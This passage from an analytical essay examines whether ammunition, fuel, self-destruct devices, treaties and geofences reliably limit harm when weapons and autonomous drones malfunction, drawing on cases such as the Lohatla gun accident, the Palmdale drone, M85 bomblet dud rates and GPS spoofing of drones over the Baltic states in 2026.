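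The accident also complicates the distinction between limits that depend on physics and those that depend on software, because the clamp that should have kept the barrels on target was hardware and the gun turned anyway. Mechanical restraints, such as the governors that the NATO workshop recommended for limiting a device's range, can wear out or break. An empty magazine is more dependable, because it stops the gun without any part having to work.

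### How long the ammunition lasts

Dividing the ammunition by the rate of fire gives the time a gun takes to run empty. The M249 fires 650 to 850 rounds a minute from a 200-round drum, according to *FM 3-22.68*.

| Gun | Rounds loaded | Rounds a minute | Time to run empty | Rounds fired in the first two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M249 | 200 | 650–850 | 14–18 seconds | 22–28 |
| 35 mm gun, one barrel | 137 | 550 | 15 seconds | 18 |
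| 35 mm gun, both barrels | 274 | 1,100 | 15 seconds | 37 |
| 35 mm gun, both barrels, with the magazines in the first newspaper story | 500 | 1,100 | 27 seconds | 37 |

A person waiting for a simple signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to react, and one barrel of the 35 mm gun fires two shells in that time. People take longer when the event is unexpected and they have to work out what to do. If the crew needed a second and a half to grasp that the gun had turned and begin to act, that barrel would have fired about 14 shells, close to Lekota's figure for the whole burst. So the trained soldiers standing within arm's reach of the gun probably could not have prevented most of the deaths.

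A quick gunner can do more about a runaway M249. Breaking the belt after five seconds keeps about two-thirds of the drum from firing, and holding the barrel steady can ensure that the rounds that do fire hit nothing important.

An autonomous weapon may leave people far more time to intervene than either gun did. The drone in the earlier worked example took two hours to fire its four missiles, while the 35 mm gun fired 274 shells in 15 seconds. A person with a clear view of what the drone was attacking could stop it after the first missile, but only if the radio link still worked.

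### Where the analogy supports the argument, and where it does not

Scharre notes that a runaway gun eventually stops. It can fire no more than 200 rounds from a 200-round drum, however badly the sear has failed. This part of the argument for limited harm also applies to an autonomous weapon.

The two accidents are weaker evidence than that general point that ammunition limits harm. In Afghanistan, a person stopped the gun by breaking the belt. At Lohatla, if Lekota's figures are right, the firing ended with more than nine-tenths of a full load unused, for reasons he did not give. Neither is a clear case of a gun that ran until it was empty. At Lohatla, the worse accident, the ammunition limit was too high to make any difference, since a magazine a fifth of the size would still have held enough shells for the whole burst.

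Scharre intends the analogy as a warning and thinks a runaway autonomous weapon would be much more dangerous than a runaway gun. One reason is that it would aim each shot at something it had wrongly classed as a target. The runaway gun in Afghanistan could not aim itself, and its bullets hit a wall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stray bullet in a hundred hits a person. A full M249 drum of 200 rounds would then hit two people, whereas an autonomous weapon with only ten rounds and an 80% hit rate would hit eight. The same number of rounds therefore does not imply the same harm from both weapons. A gun can still cause a disaster without aiming, as one did at Lohatla, but only because it happened to point down a row of people as it swung at random.

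Another difference is that machine gunners are within reach of their weapon. When the trigger no longer works, they can still cut off the ammunition and choose where the barrel points. Nobody can do either for a fully autonomous weapon a hundred kilometres away. In the damage potential formula, the time to correction can therefore be a few seconds for the gun and the whole mission for the autonomous weapon.

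People also recognise a runaway gun at once, because it keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong objects may look from a distance just like one that is working properly. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot accidents, told Scharre: "The machine doesn't know it's making a mistake." A machine gun can't detect its own malfunction either, but the gunner beside it can. If the only check on an autonomous weapon's targets is the classifier that has gone wrong, the weapon registers each wrong attack as a success, which does not trigger it to stop. An independent check, such as a second sensor of a different type, might catch the error, though it could fail as well.

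### Later uses of the analogy

Later in the same book, Scharre compares a software failure to a runaway gun. In 2012, a new automated trading system at Knight Capital, an American firm, failed to register that its orders had gone through and kept resending them. Knight had not installed a kill switch, and its engineers took 45 minutes to halt the program, which by then had made four million trades. The comparison fails on the point most important to the argument about limits, because a gun can fire only the rounds loaded into it, while Knight lost $460 million, by Scharre's figures, when it had only $365 million in assets.

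Human rights specialist James Dawes took up the analogy after UN talks in Geneva failed to agree on a ban on autonomous weapons. In *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban* (Dawes, 2021), he points out that a machine gunner can break the belt or turn the barrel away, and writes that autonomous weapons "by definition" have no such safeguard. That claim is too broad, because the crew of an Aegis ship can cut the power to a weapon that is attacking on its own. It holds only for weapons that nobody supervises.

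Dawes's more original point is that a weapon could have the same effect without being defective. He argues that an algorithm can work exactly as its designers intended and still spread terrible errors. One of his examples is a neural network, intended for hospitals in Pittsburgh, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk. His examples are of mistakes that a system repeats across many cases, so they apply more to faults shared by a whole fleet than to a single weapon that will not stop.

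But the point does affect what happens after a single failure. After a machine gun runs away, an armourer can find the worn sear, and the rule against reloading keeps the gun out of use until someone replaces the part. If an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target while every component worked to specification, inspectors would find no hardware to repair, and its crew might reload it and send it out again.

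## Do fuel limits and self-destruct devices reliably end a failure?

A runaway aircraft has to come down when its fuel is gone. On 16 August 1956, the US Navy lost control of a Grumman Hellcat over southern California. The Navy had converted the Second World War fighter into a radio-controlled target for missile tests. Soon after take-off, it stopped responding to its controllers and began a gentle climbing turn towards Los Angeles. The ground transmitter or the onboard receiver may have failed.

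The Navy had nothing nearby that could shoot the drone down, so the Air Force sent two F-89D Scorpion interceptors, each with 104 unguided rockets. The crews waited for the drone to leave the populated area. A design flaw in their automatic firing system then kept the rockets from launching, so the crews had to aim by hand. They had no gun sights, because the Air Force had removed them when it installed the automatic system. They fired all 208 rockets without bringing the drone down. It flew on until it ran out of fuel, then crashed in the desert near Palmdale, cutting three electric cables as it fell.

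Nearly all the damage came from the rockets. Most of them exploded when they hit the ground, and the fires they started burned about 1,000 acres and came within 300 feet of an explosives plant. Fragments went through houses in Palmdale, and one rocket destroyed a truck that two men had just left. It took 500 firefighters two days to control the fires. Nobody died in the incident, which became known as the Battle of Palmdale.

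The fuel limit worked as the argument for limited harm predicts. But people had good reasons not to wait for the fuel to run out, since the drone had crossed Los Angeles and then turned back towards the city. At Palmdale, the attempted correction did far more harm than the failure. The damage potential formula leaves out this possibility because, in the formula, human correction can only reduce harm.

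Waiting for a runaway aircraft to run out of fuel can also go badly, because the fuel supply determines roughly when it will come down but not what it will hit. On 4 July 1989, a Soviet MiG-23 fighter lost power shortly after taking off in Poland, and its pilot ejected. The engine recovered, and the autopilot kept the empty aircraft flying west for about 900 kilometres, across both German states and the Netherlands and into Belgium. American F-15 pilots followed it but held their fire because of the people below. When its fuel ran out, it fell on a house near Kortrijk and killed a young man inside.

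A crew that still has a radio link can choose where an aircraft without power comes down. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, describes an American MQ-9A whose fuel system shut down during a 19-hour mission in August 2025, probably because of a damaged wire. Its crew, in South Dakota, steered it without power for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing. US forces then removed sensitive equipment and demolished the wreck. This aircraft was not a runaway, but bringing a runaway weapon down in a controlled way would also require a working link, a crew to choose the landing site, and people on the ground to deal with the wreck and any unused missiles.

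### Weapons that use little or no fuel

Scharre presumes that even a system nobody can supervise will stop once its task is complete. That is reasonable for an aircraft, which uses energy every second it stays in the air, but much less so for a weapon that can stay where it is.

The sea mine is the oldest example. A contact mine on an anchor cable needs no power to stay in place, and it explodes when a ship touches it. Its single charge limits it to one attack, but endurance hardly limits it. Suppose a civilian ship would touch a particular mine once every 100 days on average. The chance that the mine sinks or damages a civilian ship is then 0.04% if it stays live for an hour, 26% for 30 days, and 97% for a year.

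A sentry gun that runs on mains electricity can operate until someone cuts the power. It can still run out of ammunition, but soldiers routinely reload sentries at fixed posts, so limiting the harm depends on those soldiers noticing that something is wrong. Uncrewed vessels can stay at sea for weeks or months, and those powered by sunlight or wind can stay longer.

Even a small drone can wait a long time if it lands. In Ukraine, operators on both sides have parked attack drones beside roads to ambush passing vehicles. Suppose a drone has a 100 watt-hour battery and uses 300 watts in flight, so it can fly for 20 minutes. If it lands, switches its motors off and uses one watt to run a camera and a small processor, it can watch a road for 50 hours and still have half its charge left for a ten-minute attack flight. A data sheet that gave its endurance as 20 minutes would count only flying time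 and greatly understate how long the drone could remain dangerous.

### Accidental minefields

A weapon that waits for targets can do harm without attacking anyone. If it stops responding to commands, like the mad guard dog in Borrie's comparison, the area it covers becomes unsafe for anyone to enter. UNIDIR lists denying an area "to friendlies as well as hostiles" among the things a failing autonomous weapon might do.

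A malfunctioning autonomous weapon's range determines how large an area it makes unsafe, and its endurance determines for how long. A sentry gun that can hit people a kilometre away makes about three square kilometres unsafe until someone disconnects it. A drone that could attack anywhere within 50 kilometres would make about 7,900 square kilometres unsafe, but only until its fuel ran out.

An accidental minefield is in some ways worse than a deliberate one. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on land mines and booby-traps, requires those who lay mines to record their locations. If hand-laid anti-personnel mines lack self-destruct and self-deactivation devices, it normally also requires a marked perimeter, fencing or a similar barrier, and soldiers to monitor the area. Nobody can make these preparations for a minefield created by a malfunction, and if the weapon moves, a map of the danger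 area soon goes out of date. The weapon may also fire on people who come to disable it. Some mines have a similar defence, an anti-handling device that sets off the mine when someone tampers with it, but the treaty bans such a device if it can keep working after the mine has shut down.

Armies have also created accidental minefields with weapons that failed to explode. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) mentions conflicts in which unexploded bomblets lay so thickly that people called the areas "dudfields". The bomblets killed civilians and kept friendly forces from moving freely.

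### Devices that end a weapon's working life

If a malfunctioning weapon's fuel would last too long, a designer can add a device to stop the weapon sooner. *Amended Protocol II* defines three such devices for mines. Missile test ranges use a fourth, remote flight termination.

| Device | How it works | What it leaves behind | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | An automatic mechanism, such as a timer, blows the weapon up | Fragments, and whatever the explosion damaged | The timer never starts, or the detonator does not work |
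| Self-neutralisation | An automatic mechanism makes the weapon unable to function, for example by blocking its detonator | An intact explosive charge | The mechanism jams |
| Self-deactivation | A part that the weapon cannot work without, such as a battery, runs out for good | An intact explosive charge | The battery lasts longer than expected |
| Remote flight termination | A person sends a radio command that shuts down the engine or breaks up the aircraft | Falling wreckage | The signal does not arrive, or the receiver or charge does not work |

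Like running out of ammunition, self-deactivation works by using something up, such as a battery, so no part has to move at the right moment. The other three methods all need a mechanism to act, sometimes after months in the ground or the shock of a launch. But self-deactivation leaves the explosive in place, and someone who finds the weapon cannot tell by looking whether the battery is dead.

Flight termination usually relies on a receiver with its own battery, separate from the flight controls, so that a fault that makes the vehicle uncontrollable is less likely to disable the receiver too. On some vehicles, an onboard computer gives the termination command when the vehicle strays, so the device depends on navigation, as a geofence does. Even a command that gets through may not end the flight at once. When SpaceX's Starship rocket lost control on its first full test flight in April 2023,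 its termination charges fired, but the rocket held together for about another 40 seconds.

Staff can keep a clear radio link to a vehicle on a test range, but often not in a war. Defense One notes that a software kill switch needs a working communications link as well as working software. A separate termination receiver doesn't depend on the software, but it still needs the link. A designer can instead make the weapon destroy itself whenever the signal stops, but then an enemy could destroy every such weapon by jamming the signal. UNIDIR points out that a commander planning a surprise attack might prefer radio silence to a link that can shut the weapon down.

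Timers and batteries need no communications link, so they suit a fully autonomous weapon best. Armies have used them for decades in mines and cluster munitions.

### Sea mines in 1907

The oldest of these rules are in Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which the US State Department publishes in full. The convention deals with contact mines and torpedoes, and it requires them to become harmless at particular moments:

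- a drifting mine, no more than one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it
- an anchored mine, as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring
- a torpedo, once it has missed its target.

An anchored mine can meet this requirement with a simple mechanical switch. Tension in the cable keeps the firing mechanism ready, and if the cable goes slack, a spring disconnects the mechanism.

The time limit for drifting mines starts when control is lost, which is also when a failure becomes hardest to correct. On the figures above, a mine that stays live for only an hour is very unlikely to hit a civilian ship. Applying the torpedo rule to rockets would have helped at Palmdale, where the rockets that missed the drone stayed live all the way to the ground.

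The convention is much weaker on anchored mines. Countries only had to "do their utmost" to make such mines harmless within a limited time. Those that did not yet own mines of the required design had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention also applied to a war only if every country fighting in it had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a law article, concludes that because of this condition the convention has not strictly applied in any war since. The article adds that the convention does not cover modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it, though it did shape the customary law that binds all countries. The 1907 rule is clear, but it provides no good evidence of how reliably such devices work.

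### Land mines that expire

*Amended Protocol II* is more precise because it limits how often a device may fail. It requires anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft to have a self-destruct mechanism, and no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The mines must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

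If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain after 30 days and up to 10 could still be working after 120. That drop requires the back-up to work in 99% of the mines whose self-destruct mechanism has failed. If the same fault also affected the back-up, so that it worked in only 95% of them, 50 of the 1,000 would still be live.

A good design makes it unlikely that one fault will stop a mine from both destroying itself and deactivating. If the mine's fuze needs electricity, a dead battery prevents the mine from working even if it has also prevented self-destruction. But the 990 or so deactivated mines would still contain explosive, and clearance teams would have to treat each of them as live.

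These are standards for designing and building the mines, not measurements of how they perform in the field. The treaty also let countries delay compliance for up to nine years. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, it requires comparable devices only "to the extent feasible" and gives no failure rate. It does not cover anti-ship mines.

### The M85: under 1% claimed, about 10% measured

There is better field evidence for cluster munitions, shells, rockets or bombs that scatter many small explosive charges over an area. The M85 is a 292-gram Israeli bomblet, and one type of artillery shell carries 49 of them. Each is designed to explode on impact. If it doesn't, a self-destruct device should set it off a few seconds later.

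When governments began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions in 2007, many experts regarded the M85 as the most reliable bomblet available. Manufacturers and several governments said that tests of bomblets with self-destruct devices had shown failure rates below 1% or 2%, and some wanted the treaty to exempt these bomblets. British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 had assumed a rate of 0.74%. Published Norwegian tests, and later British ones, had already shown rates above 1%.

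Israel fired shells carrying M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006. King and colleagues visited sites there and used empty shell casings and other parts to work out how many shells had opened over each one. They multiplied that number by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell, and compared the result with the number of unexploded bomblets, or duds, that clearance teams had found. The evidence was good enough to calculate a dud rate at three sites.

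| Site | Shells | Bomblets | Duds expected at 1% | Duds found | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 4 at most | 196 | 2 | 19 | At least 10% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 1–2 | 17 | 12% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 0–1 | 6 | 12% |
| All three | 8 | 392 | 4 | 42 | 11% |

The average for all M85s in Lebanon could be below 11%, because the researchers learned of sites only where someone had found duds and would have missed any place where every bomblet exploded. Organisations with a stake in the negotiations were also involved in the study. Norway's foreign ministry, which was leading the push for a treaty, paid for it, and one of its three authors worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears unexploded weapons and opposed exempting the M85.

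Neither reason makes the claimed rate plausible. If each bomblet had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, a single shell would leave six or more duds about once in 100,000 firings. Bomblets in one shell don't fail entirely independently, but the results at these three sites would still be very unlikely. The researchers also left out shells that opened too low or hit the ground unopened. Including the three such shells at CBU 601 Alpha would have raised the dud rate there to 25%.

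The British army fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in Iraq, and the number of duds it left depends heavily on which rate is right:

| Failure rate | Where the rate comes from | Duds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74% | British planning assumption | About 760 |
| 1% | Common claim | About 1,030 |
| 4–8% | A bomb-disposal expert's recollection of two to four duds per shell in Iraq | About 4,200–8,400 |
| 11% | The three sites in Lebanon | About 11,000 |

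The M85 still failed less often than older bomblets without self-destruct devices. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* puts the failure rate of two such types, the American M42 and M46, at 20% or more. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* reports that many of the submunitions Israel used in 2006 appear to have had a failure rate of about 25%. These figures suggest the M85 failed perhaps half as often. King and colleagues caution that newer manufacture, a better design or better storage, rather than the self-destruct device, may explain part of the difference.

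### Why the back-up failed with the main fuze

A second fuze ought to make a large difference. If the impact fuze failed in 10% of bomblets, and the self-destruct device failed independently in 10% of those, only 1% would remain as duds. King and colleagues' account of how the M85 works explains why this didn't happen:

1. The shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground and pushes the bomblets out, still spinning.
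2. The spin throws a locking pin outwards. A ribbon unfurls, and its drag unscrews the striker, a pointed pin that will later hit the detonator.
3. These two movements free a small slide that holds the detonator. The spin moves it into position under the striker and also lights a slow-burning delay.
4. When the bomblet lands, the striker hits the detonator, which sets off the main charge.
5. If that fails, the delay should fire the same detonator 15 seconds after it was lit, normally five to seven seconds after landing.

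The self-destruct device works only if the whole arming sequence has succeeded, and it uses the same detonator as the impact fuze. If the ribbon tears off, or a neighbouring bomblet dents the slot that the slide moves through, neither the device nor the fuze can work. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before either is ready.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 9% of bomblets never finish arming, and that among the rest each of the two fuzes fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. The overall dud rate is then 9.9%. A perfect self-destruct device would lower it only to 9%, because it could not destroy the bomblets that never finished arming.

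Tests had hidden the problem because testers usually fired the bomblets onto hard ground, where the impact fuze works well and the self-destruct device is seldom needed. Crews in combat also make mistakes and use older ammunition. The Norwegian tests did find that shells fired with a larger propellant charge, which spin faster, tended to leave more duds.

The extra device also made the remaining duds more dangerous to clear. A dud with two fuzes can go off by accident in more ways. Bomb-disposal staff can often make an armed dud of an older type safe by pushing the slide back, but the M85's design prevents this. UNIDIR warns more generally that back-up devices add parts and hidden interactions, and can themselves cause accidents. It doubts that reliable fail-safes for autonomous weapons are possible, and writes that the idea "may prove to be a pipe dream".

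Some advocates of the M85 quoted a much lower figure, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which left out duds that had not armed. Norwegian researchers tested whether unarmed duds were harmless by putting them in cement mixers to imitate rough handling. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*, about 24% of the duds exploded overall, and 19.4% of the M85s did.

The M85's 10% failure rate is a poor guide to how often an autonomous drone's self-destruct device would fail. The M85 is a small, cheap, mechanical object that has to survive being fired from a gun, while a drone has room for a separate timer, battery and detonator. But a drone's designers could still repeat the M85's basic mistake. If the self-destruct timer runs on the main computer, a crash could leave the drone both out of control and unable to destroy itself. A buyer most needs to know which parts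 the device shares with the rest of the weapon, and whether anyone has tested it on weapons that had already failed.

### What the 2008 treaty accepted

The governments that adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008 did not exempt the M85. According to the ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), the Red Cross committee's edition of the treaty, a weapon that scatters explosive submunitions to attack targets on the ground escapes the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

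- it contains fewer than ten of them
- each weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and attack a single target
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- each also has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban, but the M85 shell does not qualify. It carries 49 bomblets, which are far too light, cannot find a target and have a pyrotechnic self-destruct device instead of an electronic one. The submunitions that do qualify select their own targets, which makes them similar to the autonomous weapons in this debate. The treaty requires them to have two separate devices for ending a failure. It also limits each weapon to nine submunitions, so a single weapon could leave no more than nine duds even if every device failed.

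That limit on numbers matters because even a low failure rate leaves many duds when an army fires enough bomblets. By one estimate, about four million bomblets of all types were fired into southern Lebanon in 2006, and a 1% failure rate would still have left 40,000 duds. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) makes the same point with the ATACMS, an American missile that carries either a single warhead or 950 bomblets. At a 10% failure rate, 500 single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds, and 500 missiles carrying bomblets would leave 47,500.

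The organisation published this notice because Lithuania had left the treaty and other European countries were considering doing the same. Supporters of leaving said that self-destruct devices had improved significantly since 2008. Norwegian People's Aid replied that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the conclusions of the M85 study, and that it does not believe any manufacturer can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. A manufacturer's test results could not settle the disagreement, because the M85 also had good test results, but field counts like those from Lebanon could.

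## Does a geofence hold when navigation fails?

A self-destruct timer limits how long a faulty weapon stays dangerous. A geofence limits where it is dangerous, and does so purely by calculation. The machine repeats the same steps throughout its flight:

1. It estimates its own position, usually from satellite signals such as GPS. Many machines add an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation to work out how far the machine has moved.
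2. It compares this position with a boundary in its memory, typically a polygon with a minimum and a maximum altitude.
3. If the position is outside the boundary, or soon will be, the machine turns back, lands, shuts down its engine or withholds fire.

A common method for the second step is ray casting. The program draws an imaginary line outwards from the machine's position and counts how many sides of the polygon the line crosses. The position is inside the polygon if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

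A geofence can limit where a weapon moves or where it attacks. A drone one kilometre inside its boundary, carrying a missile with a range of eight kilometres, can hit objects up to seven kilometres outside without breaking a fence on movement. A fence on attack has to check the target's position, which the weapon calculates from its own position and the direction and distance to the target. An error in any of these three can put the attack in the wrong place.

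A geofence that limits where a weapon can attack is easier to make fail-safe than one that limits where it can move. Engineers can wire the weapon to fire only while the geofence program keeps sending a permission signal. If the program stops running, the signal stops and the weapon can't fire. If an aircraft's engine depended on the same kind of signal, losing it would make the aircraft fall on whatever was below. A loitering munition is an intermediate case, because even when it is blocked from attacking, it still has to come down with its warhead on board.

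### How much room a fence needs

A drone that starts to turn only when it reaches the boundary will cross it. The fence therefore has to react earlier, at a distance from the boundary of at least

*margin* = *v* × *t* + *d* + *e*

- *v* is the drone's speed over the ground.
- *t* is the delay before the drone starts to respond.
- *d* is the distance it still travels towards the boundary while it turns or stops.
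- *e* is the largest expected error in its position.

A drone flying at 50 metres a second travels 500 metres during a 10-second delay, before it has begun to turn. A computer can react much faster, but a person who has to receive a warning over a radio link, understand it and send a command back may need that long. If the drone then banks at 30 degrees, it flies a curve with a radius of about 440 metres. If it was heading straight for the boundary, it moves another 440 metres in that direction before it is flying parallel to the boundary.

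| Machine | Speed | Delay | Distance during the delay | Distance while turning or braking | Position error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone with rotors, automatic response | 15 m/s | 1 s | 15 m | 23 m | 20 m | About 60 m |
| Propeller aircraft, automatic response | 50 m/s | 1 s | 50 m | 440 m | 20 m | 510 m |
| Propeller aircraft, a person responds | 50 m/s | 10 s | 500 m | 440 m | 20 m | 960 m |
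| Jet, a person responds | 180 m/s | 10 s | 1,800 m | 3,300 m | 20 m | About 5,100 m |

The position errors are illustrative. The small drone brakes at five metres per second squared, and the jet banks at 45 degrees.

A wide margin takes up space that the operators may want to use. In a permitted area ten kilometres square, a margin of 960 metres on every side removes about a third of the area, and the jet's margin would remove all of it.

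Shutting down the engine does not always shorten the distance an aircraft travels. A small drone with rotors drops almost at once, but an aircraft with wings glides. From 1,000 metres up, one that glides ten metres forward for each metre it descends could travel ten kilometres. A geofence that limits where a drone may attack must also allow for how far its weapons travel as they fall. A bomb released from the same height by a drone flying at 50 metres a second lands about 700 metres farther on, ignoring air resistance.

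### What the margin does not cover

The margin allows for small errors in the map and in the position estimate. Larger errors can defeat it.

If one wrong digit puts the latitude of a boundary corner off by a tenth of a degree, that corner moves 11 kilometres and the program enforces the wrong boundary. A boundary can also be correct when someone draws it and wrong a month later, because displaced families have set up camp inside it or the front line has moved. The weapon's onboard checks cannot detect either problem if the map is its only information about where people are.

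Tall buildings block or reflect satellite signals, which typically shifts the position estimate by metres or tens of metres. If a receiver loses the signals altogether, the failure is more serious but easy to detect, so the designer can program a response in advance. Counterfeit signals are much harder to deal with, because the receiver continues to report a position as usual.

The computer that enforces the fence can also fail. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, a paper by Dill, Hayhurst and other NASA engineers, reports that geofences on ordinary commercial drones are usually software that shares sensors, a processor and an operating system with the autopilot. A failure of the autopilot therefore disables the fence too. The paper calls the reliability of existing geofences unknown. As an example of the danger, it cites a US Navy Fire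 Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that stopped responding to commands during a test on 2 August 2010 and flew into protected airspace around Washington.

People may also turn the fence off. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped blocking flights into restricted zones in the United States in January 2025, and its pilots now see a warning that they can dismiss. A military commander might have a good reason to widen a boundary during a mission, for example to follow an escaping target. But if the weapon accepts new boundaries by radio, an intruder with access to the link could also send one.

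### A limiter outside the autopilot

NASA's prototype geofence, Safeguard, is separate from the rest of the drone and has its own GPS receiver, inertial unit and altimeter. Engineers can attach it to many kinds of small and medium-sized drone, and operators load the boundaries from a base station before the flight. Dill and colleagues describe the principle as using a very simple system, which engineers can check thoroughly, to constrain a complex one that they can't.

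Safeguard surrounds the drone with three boundaries. The drone must never cross the outermost, called the hard boundary. The terminate boundary lies inside it, at a distance equal to the farthest the drone could travel after its motors lose power. The warning boundary lies farther in, at a multiple of that distance from the hard boundary, and the operator can adjust the multiple. The unit recalculates these distances in flight as the drone's motion changes.

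Without air resistance, a drone flying at 15 metres a second and 120 metres up would take about five seconds to fall and would travel 75 metres forward, so the terminate boundary would lie 75 metres inside the hard one. If the operator had set the multiple to two, the warning boundary would lie 150 metres inside the hard one. If the drone flew straight at the edge, its autopilot or pilot would have five seconds after the warning to turn it round before the termination signal. Wind and slowing rotors affect the actual fall, and NASA engineers later terminated the flights of two drones to collect data on it.

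The response at the terminate boundary depends on the operator. Over an empty field, the signal might just cut the motors, while near people it might also release a parachute.

Engineers checked the software unusually carefully for a prototype. NASA wrote it to its standard for mission-critical software on uncrewed spacecraft. Engineers proved many of its core functions correct, including the one that determines whether a ray crosses one side of a polygon. The proofs assume infinitely precise numbers, which no computer has, so the engineers also compared the code with the mathematical specification on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Where the code and the specification disagreed about whether a point was inside, the engineers checked that the point lay very close to an edge.

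These features make Safeguard stronger than a rule inside faulty weapon software. A bug in the program that picks targets, or a frozen autopilot, cannot alter the calculation in a separate unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the autopilot and the limiter each fail on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on one flight in a million. If one autopilot failure in 20 has a cause that also disables the limiter, such as a power fault, the drone escapes on about one flight in 20,000. Separation can therefore greatly reduce the risk of escape, but a single shared part can remove most of that benefit, as the shared detonator did in the M85.

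Dill and colleagues list power among the dependencies that designers should examine. A limiter that runs on the drone's battery may be acceptable on an electric drone, which falls when the battery dies. On a weapon with a fuel engine, a limiter without its own battery could lose power while the engine kept running.

Safeguard was still a research prototype for civil drones, using commercial hardware. In many of the test flights, the terminate signal made the drone land instead of cutting its motors, because the engineers didn't want to lose their test vehicles. In others, they left the signal unconnected. The tests support the design but do not measure how often it would stop a runaway weapon in combat.

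Another weakness of Safeguard is that its GPS receiver, though separate from the drone's, relies on the same satellites. For places with poor reception, the engineers added a second system that uses a network of small ground transmitters. That works on a test site or in a city, but an army could hardly install such a network in enemy territory, and the enemy could jam or destroy it.

### Why spoofing defeats any margin

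An enemy can interfere with satellite navigation by jamming or spoofing. Jamming drowns the satellite signals in noise until the receiver can no longer calculate a position. Livingstone (2026) explains in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* that spoofing sends a stronger counterfeit signal, which the receiver treats as genuine.

A geofence can still work under jamming, because the weapon can easily detect that it has lost the signal and withhold fire until it has a reliable position again. But an enemy can then protect a target by jamming the area around it, which gives the weapon's owners a reason to let it fire without a reliable position.

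Spoofing produces no such cue. The program compares the estimated position with the boundary and finds that the drone is inside. If the fence has a five-kilometre margin and false signals shift the estimated position 40 kilometres towards the safe side, the drone can fly 35 kilometres past the boundary before the fence reacts. Doubling the margin to ten kilometres still leaves an overshoot of 30, and the enemy can cancel that improvement by shifting the position another five. A margin works against errors with a known maximum, but a spoofer chooses the size of the error. Proving the code correct does not help either, because the code already gives the right answer for the false position it receives.

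An inertial unit can catch crude spoofing, because no drone can travel 40 kilometres in a second. A careful spoofer moves the false position gradually. At five metres a second, the error reaches 18 kilometres in an hour. An airliner-grade inertial unit drifts by roughly two kilometres in that time, so comparing its position with the satellite position would expose the spoofing. A cheap unit may drift so far that nobody could tell its error from the spoofer's.

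Military receivers can make spoofing more difficult by using encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to counterfeit, and antennas that can reject signals from the ground. An enemy can still try to jam the receivers.

A limit on armed flight time or fuel can protect the far side of a border, as a geofence is meant to, without relying on satellites. A drone launched 90 kilometres from a border and flying at 50 metres a second needs 30 minutes to reach it, or somewhat less with a tailwind. A timer that disarmed the drone after 20 minutes would protect the far side however wrong its estimate of its position was. With fuel for only 60 kilometres, the drone could not reach the border. But this protection works only for weapons with short missions, and long-range strike drones have the fuel to cross several borders.

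### The Baltic drones of 2026

In the spring of 2026, drones that Ukraine had launched at targets in Russia repeatedly ended up in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all members of NATO. Drones had hit all three countries by the end of March, and one drone struck the chimney of a power plant.

The most damaging of these incidents came on 7 May. Two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot at Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border (Höller 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). They damaged four empty oil tanks, and firefighters put out a smouldering patch of about 30 square metres. Nobody was hurt. Schools in the town closed, three municipalities declared air-raid alerts, and French fighter jets on NATO patrol took off.

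Nobody shot the drones down. Latvian officials first said they could not guarantee the safety of people and infrastructure below, the same concern that had kept American pilots from shooting down the runaway MiG-23. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, then reversed this position and said Latvia must shoot such drones down. He resigned on 10 May, after the prime minister said he had lost her trust.

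On the day Sprūds resigned, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian. He blamed Russian electronic warfare, which he said was "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia".

On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down another drone over Estonia. According to Livingstone, this was the first time an allied jet had downed a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day, a drone alert in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, sent people into shelters, closed the airport and emptied parliament.

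Lithuania said the following week that it had counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, and that they could reach up to 450 kilometres. Livingstone places them in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Ukraine's interceptor drones, which it launches to stop incoming attacks, have gone astray in the same way as its strike drones.

In a further incursion on 8 June, allied forces shot down a drone over eastern Latvia that had come from Russia, according to Euronews' *Drone from Russia shot down in eastern Latvia, military says* (2026). Latvia again blamed Russian electronic warfare, according to CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot* (2026).

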